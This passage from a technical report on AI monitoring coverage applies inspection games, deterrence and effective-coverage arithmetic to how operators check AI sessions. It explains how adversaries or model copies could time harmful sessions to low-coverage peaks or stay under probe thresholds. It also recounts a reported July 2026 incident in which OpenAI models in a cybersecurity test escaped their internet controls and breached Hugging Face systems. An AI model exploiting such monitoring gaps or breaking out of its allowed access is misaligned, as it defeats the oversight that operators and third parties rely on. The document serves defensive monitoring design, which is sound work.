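8. Pause an activity if nobody has cleared a highest-priority alert about it within 30 minutes.

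9. Allow only a named manager on duty to lift a hold or switch off a check. End every exception after an hour unless the manager renews it, and record the reason.

The operator also needs measurements that reveal when the policy is failing:

| Measurement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Irreversible actions carried out without a verdict | Any at all |
| Age of the oldest waiting check, by type | Over the limit for that type |
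| Time of day when the backlog clears | Later each day, or after the next peak begins |
| Share of audit checks completed, by hour of the session | Lower for sessions from peak hours |
| Checks that time out, by session length | More common in long sessions |
| Recall on known harmful test sessions | Lower at peak than at night |
| Exceptions to holds | Managers keep renewing the same one |

The age of the oldest unfinished check is more useful than the average wait, because thousands of quick checks can keep the average low even when one has been stuck since morning. The recall test needs about 200 harmful test sessions at peak and another 200 at night to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%.

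Before relying on the policy, the operator should rehearse a failure. Staff could switch off a fifth of the monitoring hardware during a moderately busy hour while test agents attempt harmless stand-ins for irreversible actions. If any of those actions goes through without a verdict, the service is failing open where the policy requires it to fail closed.

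## Allocating checks when an adversary can choose the moment

In the example, the plan that drops excess checks at peak load still catches 0.9 harmful sessions a day if harm is equally common at all hours. Suppose instead that one person runs all ten harmful sessions at the peak, when only 5.6% of sessions get a full check. The operator pays for the same 100,000 checks but now catches 0.5 a day. An adversary who times harmful sessions for when coverage is low can therefore undermine a plan that works well against accidents.

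### The inspection game

Mathematicians began studying this problem for nuclear arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) examines how an inspector with a limited number of inspections should spread them over a fixed period, or over a series of events such as tremors that might be secret bomb tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

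*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a version of Dresher's game in which a violator wants to break the rules once and can count the inspector's visits. The inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the same period. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. If the inspector always chooses the first period, or always the second, the violator acts in the other, so the inspector has to choose at random.

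The best probability of inspecting in each period depends on the penalty. If a violator who is caught loses only the gain from the violation, von Stengel's formula gives each period an equal chance of inspection. If the violator also faces a penalty as large as the gain, the inspector should inspect in the first period one time in three and otherwise save the visit for the second. A violator who sees the inspector use the last visit early can break the rules safely afterwards, so the inspector has a reason to wait.

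An AI operator can avoid that problem by giving every session an independent 10% chance of a check, instead of running checks until a daily quota is used up. An adversary then can't use earlier checks to predict later ones. The daily total will typically differ from 100,000 by about 300.

Von Stengel also allows for several violations of different value, with the game ending at the first catch. The inspector's optimal probabilities of checking do not depend on how many violations the other side intends or what each is worth. This helps an operator, who never knows how many harmful sessions have already got through.

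### Equal stakes call for equal rates

Suppose the operator commits to a coverage rate for the peak and another for the rest of the day, and the adversary learns both. A harmful session does the same damage at any hour. Since 60% of sessions occur at the peak, the budget requires:

60% × peak coverage + 40% × off-peak coverage = 10%

The adversary will act in whichever period has the lower rate. If both rates are 10%, the operator has a 9% chance of catching each harmful session, whenever it happens. No other split can guarantee a 9% chance, because raising one rate means lowering the other.

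Keeping the rate of checks constant requires the number of checks to rise in proportion to traffic, as it does in the plan that queues the peak's excess checks instead of dropping them.

Strictly, the operator should equalise the chance of catching a harmful session, which is coverage multiplied by recall, across the day. One plan for the peak kept coverage at 10% by giving about three quarters of the selected sessions a short check with 60% recall. Under that plan, the chance is 6.8% at the peak and 9% at night, so the peak is still the better time for an adversary to act.

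### How large a penalty deters

An adversary with something to lose may decide not to act at all. Let *G* be what it gains from a successful harmful session, *L* what it loses if the operator catches it, and *x* the chance of a catch. It expects to lose by acting if:

*x* × *L* > (1 − *x*) × *G*, or *L* / *G* > (1 − *x*) / *x*

At 10% coverage and 90% recall, *x* is 9%, so the loss must exceed 0.91 / 0.09 = 10.1 times the gain. At the 5.6% coverage during the peak, *x* is 5% and the loss must exceed 19 times the gain. At 16.7%, the coverage in other hours when the operator drops excess checks, 5.7 times is enough. Avenhaus (2004) derives an equivalent condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state tempted to break an arms treaty.

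The same ratio is the average number of harmful sessions an adversary completes before first being caught. If the only punishment is a closed account, 10% coverage will deter a customer only if the account is worth more to them than ten successful misuses, so closing accounts that take a minute to replace won't deter anyone.

Avenhaus also applies this reasoning to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. For a passenger who cares only about money, paying and dodging cost the same on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, that chance is 5%. Munich's actual figures roughly met this condition. In the model, fines then cover the cost of checking, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half their cost.

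Avenhaus suggests two reasons. Regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the check began, and passengers differed greatly in how often and at what hours they travelled. The first reason matters more to an AI operator, because checking at the correct average rate won't deter anyone who can tell when a check is coming.

Deterrence also depends on whether the adversary believes the operator will keep checking. In a model where inspections sometimes raise false alarms, Avenhaus finds that a state will cheat some of the time if the inspector decides each time whether to inspect, but will comply if the inspector can credibly commit to an announced policy. An AI operator may be tempted to cut checks after months of finding nothing, and a patient adversary could wait for that.

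### When harm is worse at one time of day

A harmful session might do more damage at the peak, for example because more customers are online or because staff respond more slowly. If an adversary ignores penalties and tries to do as much damage as possible, the operator's best split makes both periods equally attractive:

peak harm × (1 − 0.9 × peak coverage) = off-peak harm × (1 − 0.9 × off-peak coverage)

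The table compares this split with the one against an adversary whose gain equals the harm and whose penalty is ten times the off-peak gain.

| Harm at the peak | Peak coverage, no penalty | Off-peak coverage, no penalty | Peak coverage, with penalty | Off-peak coverage, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as off-peak | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% worse | 12.0% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 10% worse | 13.9% | 4.2% | 10.4% | 9.5% |
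| 20% worse | 16.7% | 0% | 10.7% | 8.9% |

Without penalties, the split is extremely sensitive to small differences in harm, because checks at 10% coverage reduce the damage an adversary can expect to do by only 9%. To cancel out 5% more harm at the peak, the chance of catching the adversary must be about 4.5 percentage points higher there than off-peak, which is half of that 9%. Once peak harm is more than about 18% worse, the peak stays more attractive than unchecked off-peak hours even when it gets the whole budget, so all the checks go to the peak.

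Penalties make the split much more stable. If an adversary that is caught loses its gain and also incurs a penalty ten times as large, each point of coverage matters about eleven times as much, so a small shift in coverage can offset a large difference in harm.

No operator can estimate the harm at different hours to within 5%, so it would be unwise to follow the first pair of columns exactly, and equal rates are the better default. Let the damage from an unchecked off-peak session be 1. If the operator puts every check at the peak and harm there is no worse, an adversary can act off-peak and do an expected 1.00 of damage, compared with 0.91 under equal rates. If the operator keeps equal rates and peak harm is really 20% worse, the expected damage is 1.09, compared with 1.02 under the best split. The two mistakes are similar in size, but the first also leaves 400,000 sessions a day with no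 checks, so the operator would have no evidence of the mistake.

Differences between types of agent matter more, because the possible damage can vary a hundredfold. Avenhaus notes that in arms control, inspectors should put more effort where violators have more to gain, and that violations will concentrate there too. The three-stream plan based on marginal value follows this principle fairly well by checking every production agent and 5% of coding agents. An adversary who could use any stream would expect to do 10 points of damage with a production agent, about 9.5 with a coding agent and 1 in chat. With 10% coverage of every stream, the adversary would expect to do 91 points of damage with a production agent.

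### If the adversary gets past the screen

The cascade has a 72% chance of catching an ordinary harmful session, which is enough to deter anyone whose penalty is more than 0.4 times the gain. But only the random audit sample can catch a harmful session that the probe never escalates.

With the 5.2% random sample that the leftover budget allows, the chance of a catch is 4.6%, and the deterrence ratio rises from 0.4 to 20.5. Without the sample, such a session would have no risk of being caught. The sample therefore sets the system's minimum chance of a catch, and it is the only part that works equally well whatever the adversary knows about the probe.

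The lowest sampling rate sets the minimum chance of catching an adversary. Checking one in five near misses and one in fifty low-scoring sessions was a good way to learn about accidental harm, but someone who can keep scores low faces only the one-in-fifty rate. Their chance of being caught is 1.8%, so the penalty would have to be about 55 times the gain to deter them. An operator who worries mainly about deliberate evasion should sample all unescalated sessions at the same rate and accept finding fewer harmful ones.

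### Which flags to review first

The same problem arises when people review flags. Reviewers who can't handle every flag usually start with the most serious kind. If they always run out of time before reaching the less serious kind, an adversary who knows this can do the less serious harm without risk of being caught.

Suppose the monitors raise 250 flags a day about database access and 250 about suspicious emails, but reviewers can check only 250 flags a day. A missed database attack does 10 points of damage and a missed email attack does 4. For simplicity, assume that every attack raises a flag and that reviewers recognise any attack they check.

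| How reviewers spend their time | Database flags reviewed | Email flags reviewed | Damage the adversary can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database flags first | 100% | 0% | 4.0, by email |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 5.0, by database |
| Four fifths on database flags | 80% | 20% | 3.2, by email |
| Balanced by damage | 71% | 29% | 2.9, by either |

Reviewing in strict order of severity is still best for accidents, because nobody chooses which kind of accident happens. Most operators face both accidents and deliberate misuse, and the third row is a simple compromise. Reviewers take most flags in order of severity and set aside a fifth of their time for flags drawn at random from the rest. The random draw matters here, as it does with sessions, because if reviewers always took the oldest email flags first, an adversary might be able to predict which ones they would never reach.

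### When concentrated checks work better

Checks spread equally can be too sparse to deter anyone. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) examines when it is better to concentrate incentives, using speeding drivers as a metaphor for students preparing for an exam. Lazear finds that when learning takes students a lot of effort, teachers should announce exactly what the test will cover, because a test that might cover anything gives these students too little reason to study any part of the subject.

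*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) makes a similar argument about policing. In its example, half of 100 citizens would commit a crime unless they were certain of getting caught, and the police can check only 50 people. If the police choose those 50 at random, nobody is certain of getting caught, so all 50 would-be criminals commit a crime. If half of the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 would-be criminals with blue eyes go ahead. Eye colour is unrelated to crime in this example and serves only to divide people into groups they can't leave.

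An AI operator could do something similar with verified business customers. Suppose those who consider misusing the service would lose five times as much from being caught as they would gain from succeeding. At 10% coverage, the loss has to be more than 10.1 times the gain to deter misuse, so equal coverage deters none of them and catches 9% of their harmful sessions. Deterring them takes coverage of about 18.5%, which the budget can provide for 54% of customers if they all use the service equally. If the operator tells those customers about the extra checks and leaves the rest unchecked, it prevents 54% of the harm instead of catching 9%.

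Concentrating checks on one group works only under fairly narrow conditions. The penalty must be too small to deter customers when coverage is equal, but large enough to deter those in the checked group when coverage is concentrated. If customers stood to lose fifteen times their gain, the operator could deter everyone with equal coverage of 7%. Customers must also be told which group they are in and believe it. Most importantly, they must be unable to switch groups. If they could open a second account in the unchecked group, misuse would shift there and the operator would catch none of it.

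Hours of the day don't meet that last condition, because almost anyone can wait until evening. So an operator trying to deter people who can choose when to act should not concentrate checks at particular hours. Verified organisations are better groups, and rotating the extra checks among them would share the burden more fairly.

Eeckhout and colleagues extend the eye-colour example to find the best policy for any distribution of temptation. The police never need more than two levels of checking, and the lower level can be above zero. In Lazear's version, part of the material is never tested, but Eeckhout and colleagues show that this is generally not the best policy. An AI operator needs some random checks in the lower group anyway, to find out what happens there.

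Traffic police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders announced that they would use radar on a specific stretch of road during a six-hour period. Eeckhout and colleagues analysed about 5.6 million passing vehicles from 2000 to 2003. On the A10 motorway, a driver's chance of passing an active radar was about 20% during announced periods and 0.8% at other times. After adjustments for weather, traffic and time of travel, announcements reduced speeding there by 5 to 15.5%, depending on the statistical method. On the other two roads in the study, the reductions were between 2 and 10%.

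So a 24-fold increase in checking had a clear but modest effect. Some drivers may not have heard the announcements. An operator who used the arithmetic above to predict an end to misuse in the checked group would probably be wrong.

The Belgian police could issue only a limited number of tickets, while the radar cost almost nothing to run. This limit strengthens the case for concentrating checks, because people in a heavily checked group commit fewer offences and use up fewer tickets. An AI operator with too few reviewers doesn't get the same benefit, because almost all of its flags are false alarms, and the number of false alarms depends on how many sessions it checks, however well customers behave.

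### Evidence that people time violations

The best evidence that people time their behavior around checks comes from air pollution in the United States. Many monitoring sites measure fine particles only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to measure particles on all days at 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Since no natural process or working week follows a six-day cycle, a difference between monitored and unmonitored days would suggest that people were responding to the calendar.

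Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% in areas where the previous month's particle level had exceeded the annual legal standard, and close to zero where the air had recently been clean. The gap disappeared when a monitoring site closed, and Zou found none at sites that measured every day. These results are strong evidence that someone was responding to the monitoring schedule.

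Local governments probably played a part, since they face penalties if their area fails the standard and have forecasts that show when a bad reading is likely. Zou found that they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Factories could hardly have coordinated such a response alone. A company that uses an AI service and faces a penalty for its employees' misuse is in a similar position, because it may have more reason than any employee to behave well only when someone is checking.

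At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. Doubling the number of checks seems to have removed most of the problem, although Zou still found a response at some of these sites. A random schedule might have done as much with no additional measurements, but the EPA had avoided one because of the administrative cost of sending staff out on irregular days. Software can select sessions to check at random without that cost.

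Economic theory supports the random schedule. According to a Cato Institute brief (2022), random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. The brief also warns against judging enforcement by its immediate effect, before people have time to find ways around it. An operator who sees misuse fall after announcing more checks should measure misuse again some months later.

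*Temporal displacement of environmental crime* (Vollaard, 2017) examines the role of time of day in illegal oil discharges from ships in the Dutch part of the North Sea, using records of surveillance flights from 1992 to 2011. Coast Guard aircraft can detect a slick by radar at any hour. But after dark, an observer on board can't confirm by eye that the slick is oil, so the ship's owner can contest the evidence in court.

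Ships might also discharge more oil in the evening because of onboard routines. Sunset moves through the year while routines follow the clock, so Vollaard could separate the two explanations. Discharges rose suddenly after sunset in all seasons, which suggests that crews were responding to the weaker evidence.

Vollaard's 2015 working paper adds that this pattern appeared only after 1999, when regulation tightened. By then, total discharges had fallen considerably, so fairly few moved into the night. Tighter enforcement had prevented far more pollution than it displaced. An operator who finds misuse moving to quiet hours should therefore see whether total misuse has fallen before concluding that the checks have failed.

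The aircraft could still detect slicks at night, but a detection was less likely to lead to a conviction. An AI operator would have a similar problem if it ran checks at the same rate day and night but its reviewers worked only in the daytime. If customers learned that the operator acted only on daytime flags, equal coverage would not stop them from moving misuse to the night.

Monitors can also stop recording at times that suit the people being monitored. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether air pollution monitors in the United States stopped recording on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City recorded 33% less often on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. In an AI company, a team should not be able to decide when the monitor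 checking its agents is down for maintenance.

### Could users or models do the same?

Nobody appears to have documented an AI model or a user of an AI service timing harmful sessions to busy periods. The pollution and oil studies show that people and organisations exploit predictable gaps when they have a reason to, so some users of AI services plausibly would too, but the studies don't provide an estimate of how many.

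Users can tell roughly when a service is busy, because answers slow down and most offices keep similar hours. They normally can't see how the operator divides its chips between generation and monitoring, or how many checks are waiting. But the operator shouldn't rely on this staying hidden, because a determined adversary only has to guess that monitoring is weakest at peak times.

A model usually has little information for choosing its moment. It works from the text in its session, so it has the time of day only if the prompt or a tool supplies it, and it usually has no information about load. It also rarely decides when it runs, because a user or a scheduled task starts the session. An agent that works on the operator's own systems poses a greater risk, since it may be able to read dashboards or schedule jobs. The operator can remove most of this risk by denying the agent access to monitoring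 queues and capacity figures, and by fully checking any session that tries to read them.

Unlike a human adversary, a model may also run as thousands of copies at once. Unrelated customers will probably choose different moments to misuse a service, but copies of one model have the same weights, so they may react to the same circumstances in the same way without communicating. If something about busy periods triggered harmful behaviour in one copy, it could trigger it in many others within the hour.

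With many copies, the operator is likely to discover the problem, but perhaps not in time. Suppose 100 copies each run one harmful session in the same peak hour. At 5.6% coverage, the operator has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one, because random sampling is best at detecting repeated harm. But on average it catches only five of the 100, and if the checks wait hours in a queue, all the sessions will have finished before the first catch. Raising coverage to 10% would increase the average to nine. If the behaviour were still spreading, shortening the queue would help more, because the operator could pause the other copies after the first catch.

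Equal coverage matters most when a model or a person does something harmful only once. There is no second opportunity to catch it, so the two plans differ only in whether they have a 5% or a 9% chance of catching it.

Being caught once can also have much larger consequences for a model than for a customer, because the operator may retrain or withdraw every copy. In theory, this makes the penalty far larger than the gain. But without evidence that models respond to the threat of a check, operators should apply the deterrence formula only to customers.

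### Publishing coverage rates or keeping them secret

An operator can't deter people with checks they don't know about. In Eeckhout and colleagues' model, citizens respond to the police only because they know how closely the police watch their group. Von Stengel finds that if the inspector commits to a random schedule and the other side knows the odds, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The inspector does better than without the commitment, even though the odds of inspection are the same.

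The effect of publishing the check rate depends on what rate people had assumed. To deter a customer who assumes that the operator checks 1% of sessions, a penalty must be at least 110 times the gain from misuse. If that customer learns that the true rate is 10%, a penalty of 10.1 times the gain is enough. But a penalty of 4.6 times the gain would have deterred a customer who had assumed 20%, so the announcement makes misuse more attractive to that customer. An operator with very low coverage may therefore deter more people by saying only that it makes random checks.

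Keeping the rates secret does little to protect a plan that checks more at some hours than at others. Customers who share their experiences can gradually work out when misuse has consequences, and staff who leave the company still know the rates. The company can also quietly cut a secret rate when chips are short. If the rate is the same at all hours, publishing it doesn't help an adversary choose a moment.

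The Belgian police announced a stretch of road and a six-hour period, but concealed the radar's exact location, the direction it faced and how long it would operate. Drivers knew that their risk of being caught was higher, but not where they could safely speed. By contrast, anyone could see from the EPA's calendar which five days out of six were free of measurement.

An AI operator can sensibly follow the example of the police. It can publish a minimum rate for random checks, say 5% of all sessions, and state that the rate is the same at every hour. It should keep secret which sessions it selects, the probe's threshold and the length of the current backlog. For after-the-fact checks, it can select sessions after they end, so that nothing in a session could reveal whether a check will follow.

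If coverage still falls at the peak, the operator should not publish rates by the hour until it has fixed the problem. A daily average would be accurate but misleading, since customers would take it for the chance of a check at any time. The operator could instead publish the lowest hourly rate, which is 5.6% in the example. Printing that next to the 10% average might embarrass the operator into giving the monitoring team more hardware.

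## Measuring how much was really covered

Even an honestly reported hourly rate shows only how many sessions a monitor checked. Some of those checks will have missed harm or found it too late. The rate also leaves out any work the operator never counted.

### How a coverage figure can mislead

The first question about a coverage figure is what total it is a share of. An operator who counts sessions from the monitor's own records will miss any service that nobody connected to the monitor, so reported coverage can be 100% while a whole class of work runs unchecked.

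Measured coverage also depends on the unit. Suppose a company runs 999 sessions of 1,000 tokens each and one session of a million tokens, and monitors all but the long one. It has monitored 99.9% of its sessions but only about half of its tokens. A company that reports the share of "traffic" it monitors could mean either.

A session can also count as checked even if the check was poor. If the example's operator switches to the short check at the peak, coverage stays the same while recall falls from 90% to 60%. A session whose check timed out or returned no score may also count, unless someone has configured the software to exclude it.

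Finally, a coverage figure ignores timing. A flag raised after the harm window has closed counts as much as one that stopped a theft.

### Effective coverage

An operator can account for all three problems by multiplying three shares:

effective coverage = share checked × recall × share of flags in time to act

The result is the share of harmful sessions that the operator catches in time to prevent the damage. The time available depends on the harm.

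Suppose the example's operator runs the cascade and announces that it monitors every session. In fact, 100,000 of the million daily sessions come through an older interface that has no probe, so the share checked is 90%. The cascade's recall is 72% with full checks and 48% with short ones. If a third of escalated sessions get the short check, recall averages 64%. Three quarters of the correct flags arrive in time:

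90% × 64% × 75% ≈ 43%.

The operator catches about 4.3 of the ten harmful sessions in time. Effective coverage would rise to 48% if the operator connected the old interface, to about 49% if it used only full checks, and to 58% if it got every flag out in time, so this operator should reduce delays first.

The formula is exact only if each share refers to the harmful sessions left by the step before:

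(checked / all harmful) × (flagged / checked) × (in time / flagged) = in time / all harmful

Operators usually know what share of all sessions they checked, and have to assume that they checked the same share of harmful sessions. That assumption fails when the unchecked sessions are more dangerous than the rest. If the old interface carried four of the ten harmful sessions instead of one, effective coverage would be 29%, even though the operator still checked 90% of sessions.

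For a cascade, the share checked is the share of sessions that enter the screen, and recall is the recall of the whole cascade. An operator who instead used the 5% of sessions that get a full check as the share checked would calculate a catch rate of 4.5% before accounting for delays, when the true figure is 72%.

### Two figures for one company

A coverage figure depends on which traffic is counted. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI said its monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic. According to IT Brief UK, the exceptions were mainly custom or local setups, and in standard coding deployments the monitor saw the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

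METR later estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

That estimate counts only GPT-5.5 and models that match or exceed its abilities, and only when agents used them through the Responses API, an OpenAI interface that lets programs call its models. It leaves out agents on a separate research service whose size METR could not determine. "Eligible" means that the traffic was supposed to go to a monitor. Errors or heavy load could have prevented some checks, so the share with a finished check may have been lower. The estimate is also out of date, because *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) covers the system as it existed through July 21 and does not evaluate the changes then in progress.

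Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's covers coding agents and METR's covers agents of all kinds. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate as 99.2%. If coding agents produced 70% of the traffic and half of the other agents' traffic was eligible, the total would be:

70% × 99.2% + 30% × 50% ≈ 84%.

That is near the middle of METR's range. The 70% and the 50% are invented, but many other combinations would also fit.

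A smaller discrepancy remains for coding agents. An eligible share of 99.2% leaves 0.8% outside monitoring, at least eight times as much as OpenAI reported in March. The system may have changed in the four months between the two figures, or the figures may cover different things. OpenAI's wording has also become less precise. In August, it said that before the July incident it had monitored "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage", which could mean 99.9% or 80%.

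None of these figures is an effective coverage rate, since they leave out recall and timing.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The share checked was therefore zero, so the monitors' effective coverage was also zero, regardless of their recall.

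OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. But the cybersecurity evaluations ran with weaker safeguards than customers get, because they were meant to find out what the models could do. An average over all the company's traffic would have hidden this gap if the evaluations were a small part of the total.

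The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity involving credentials, which led OpenAI to the agents. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to apply its 30-minute pause rule.

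This is OpenAI's own account of what its system would have done. OpenAI also reports that, while investigating, it used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour in the incident. If the system in the comparison included those improvements, it had an advantage that no monitor would have had in July. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using disallowed internet access, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

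The claim that monitoring would have caught the agents is still plausible, since they wrote openly about attacking a third party. The figure of more than a day is less certain.

### Planting harmful sessions

An operator can measure effective coverage directly by planting sessions that it knows to be harmful and following them through the system. The planted agents should use stand-in tools, so that a deleted database or a sent email is not real. Suppose the example's operator plants 500 sessions over a month, spread across services and hours in the same proportions as real traffic:

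| Stage | Planted sessions left | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 500 | 100% |
| Screened by the probe | 450 | 90% |
| Escalated to a full or short check | 360 | 72% |
| Flagged by that check | 288 | 58% |
| Sent to a reviewer after later filters | 259 | 52% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 233 | 47% |
| Confirmed in time to act | 175 | 35% |

The result is 35% instead of 43% because later filters and reviewers each discarded a tenth of the cases that reached them. If a person has to confirm a flag before anything happens, only confirmed flags should count. With 500 cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

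The published tests do not go this far. GovAI found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had released any information about their after-the-fact monitoring of internal agents. Anthropic's published results, described earlier, go only as far as the "Flagged by that check" row of the table. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. If they noticed ten of 100 harmful sessions and the monitor flagged all ten, the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

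GovAI asks companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of staged attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the time between an attack and its detection. With these figures, an outsider could fill in most of the table and approximate effective coverage.

Its last recommendation is that staged attacks should resemble real ones, which is the hardest to follow because nobody has many real attacks to copy. One method is to take recordings of ordinary sessions and alter only the steps that carry out the harm, so that the monitor can't recognise a planted session by its style. People who did not build the monitor should write those steps, because the builders would tend to write the kinds of harm they had already thought of.

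The operator should also start planted sessions the same way as real ones, on every system that runs agents. Testers often hand finished transcripts straight to the monitor instead, which measures recall but can't show that a service has no monitor. OpenAI's monitors could have scored very well on such a test during the week of the Hugging Face breach.

### Replaying incidents

Replaying real incidents avoids the problem of making test cases realistic. The operator feeds the records of an incident to the current monitor in their original order and notes when the first alert would have gone out. The monitor must receive only what was available at each moment. The replay should also include normal daily queues, because an alert that takes a minute on idle hardware may take hours at peak load.

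Developers adjust a monitor after an incident, so it should catch that incident when it is replayed. A fairer replay uses a version of the monitor from before the adjustment, or an incident the developers have never seen. The operator should also run the same monitor on harmless sessions from the same period. A monitor that would have paged the security team a day early is much less useful if it would also have sent them 200 false alarms that week.

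Even a fair replay is a single case. It can prove that a monitor would have missed something, but one success is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident.

### Auditing ordinary traffic

Planted cases and replays depend on known kinds of harm. Random audits of ordinary traffic can find other kinds, and they let the operator estimate how much harm the screen misses. They can also show whether the checks took place.

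To measure coverage, the auditor should sample sessions from billing or computing records instead of the monitor's records, then trace each one to establish whether a check started and finished, how much of the session the monitor read, and when it returned a verdict. By the rule of three, 300 traced sessions without a gap support a claim of 99% coverage, and a claim of 99.9% requires about 3,000. Tracing needs no judgement about harm, so software can do most of it.

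The records have to be complete. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every AI company keep a database of all the computing it does, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry would give the type of work, with monitoring as a separate type. Dean and Larsen designed the database to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a coverage auditor could use it to list everything that ran and look for work with no monitoring attached.

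Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against a company that wants to cheat, and argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be enough to expose a large class of unmonitored work but not to confirm a claim of 99.9% coverage.

### What Anthropic has started to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements for AI companies and released a snapshot of its own figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The second measurement includes Anthropic's ability to intervene in what agents do on its own systems. This is a good choice because a company can record everything an agent does and still be unable to stop it.

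The compute measurement could help an outsider judge whether monitoring is keeping up with the agents' work, provided that the company reports monitoring compute separately. If a company's agents used three times as much compute as a year earlier and its monitors used the same amount, the outsider should ask what monitoring the company had cut. More efficient monitors might explain the difference, as Anthropic's own classifiers show. But compute is a poor measure of coverage, since a company could use a lot of it to monitor one service and none to monitor another.

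Anthropic measures oversight of agents inside the company, so its figures don't describe the monitoring of customers' sessions. It also produces the figures itself. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor such figures and verify its safety practices. The evaluators will be most useful if they can choose which systems to examine, because the company's own list may omit systems it forgot to monitor.

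### A one-page coverage report

A regulator or a large customer could ask an operator for a single page like the one below, which covers the three-stream version of the example service. The probe screens every stream, and full checks go to the top 1% of chats, the top 9.9% of coding sessions and 63% of production sessions. At the peak, half of the checks on chats and coding agents are short. The recall and timing figures come from planted sessions.

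| Type of work and hours | Sessions per day | Share checked | Recall | Flags in time | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, peak | 540,000 | 90% | 41% | 60% | 22% |
| Chat, other hours | 360,000 | 100% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Coding agents, peak | 57,000 | 95% | 66% | 50% | 31% |
| Coding agents, other hours | 38,000 | 100% | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Production agents, peak | 3,000 | 100% | 88% | 40% | 35% |
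| Production agents, other hours | 2,000 | 100% | 88% | 70% | 62% |

An operator could truthfully call this service "94% monitored", but effective coverage is 37% when weighted by where the ten harmful sessions occur. Production agents have the best figures for checks and recall, but at the peak most of their flags come too late. Failures by these agents also do the most damage, so the operator should move their checks to the front of the queue or make them blocking before it extends checks to the 10% of peak chats that go unchecked.

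The second half of the page shows what happened to each kind of check:

| Check | Due | Finished as designed | Shortened | Failed or dropped | 95% finished within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1,000,000 | 943,000 | 0 | 57,000 | The session itself |
| Full check after escalation | 20,700 | 15,600 | 5,100 | 0 | 5 hours |
| Random audit sample | 10,000 | 9,700 | 0 | 300 | 20 hours |

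The operator can produce this table for every hour of the day, because it doesn't require knowing which sessions were harmful. Measuring recall hourly would take far too many planted sessions. Each of the six rows in the first table already needs about 200 planted sessions for a margin of error of seven points, so two periods a day is a realistic limit.

Four notes should fit underneath:

- Everything that ran during the period but is missing from the tables, with its share of total compute and the reason for leaving it out.
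- The number of planted sessions, who wrote them and which kinds of harm they contained.
- The number of harmful sessions that the random audit confirmed, and the highest rate of missed harm consistent with that result.
- Any change of model or monitor during the period, and the name of whoever verified the figures.

The first note would have mattered most at OpenAI in July, because it would have had to list the cybersecurity evaluations.

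As with hourly rates, the operator can publish only the lowest figure for each type of work and give the full page to an auditor in confidence. In this example, the published figures would be 22% for chat, 31% for coding agents and 35% for production agents.
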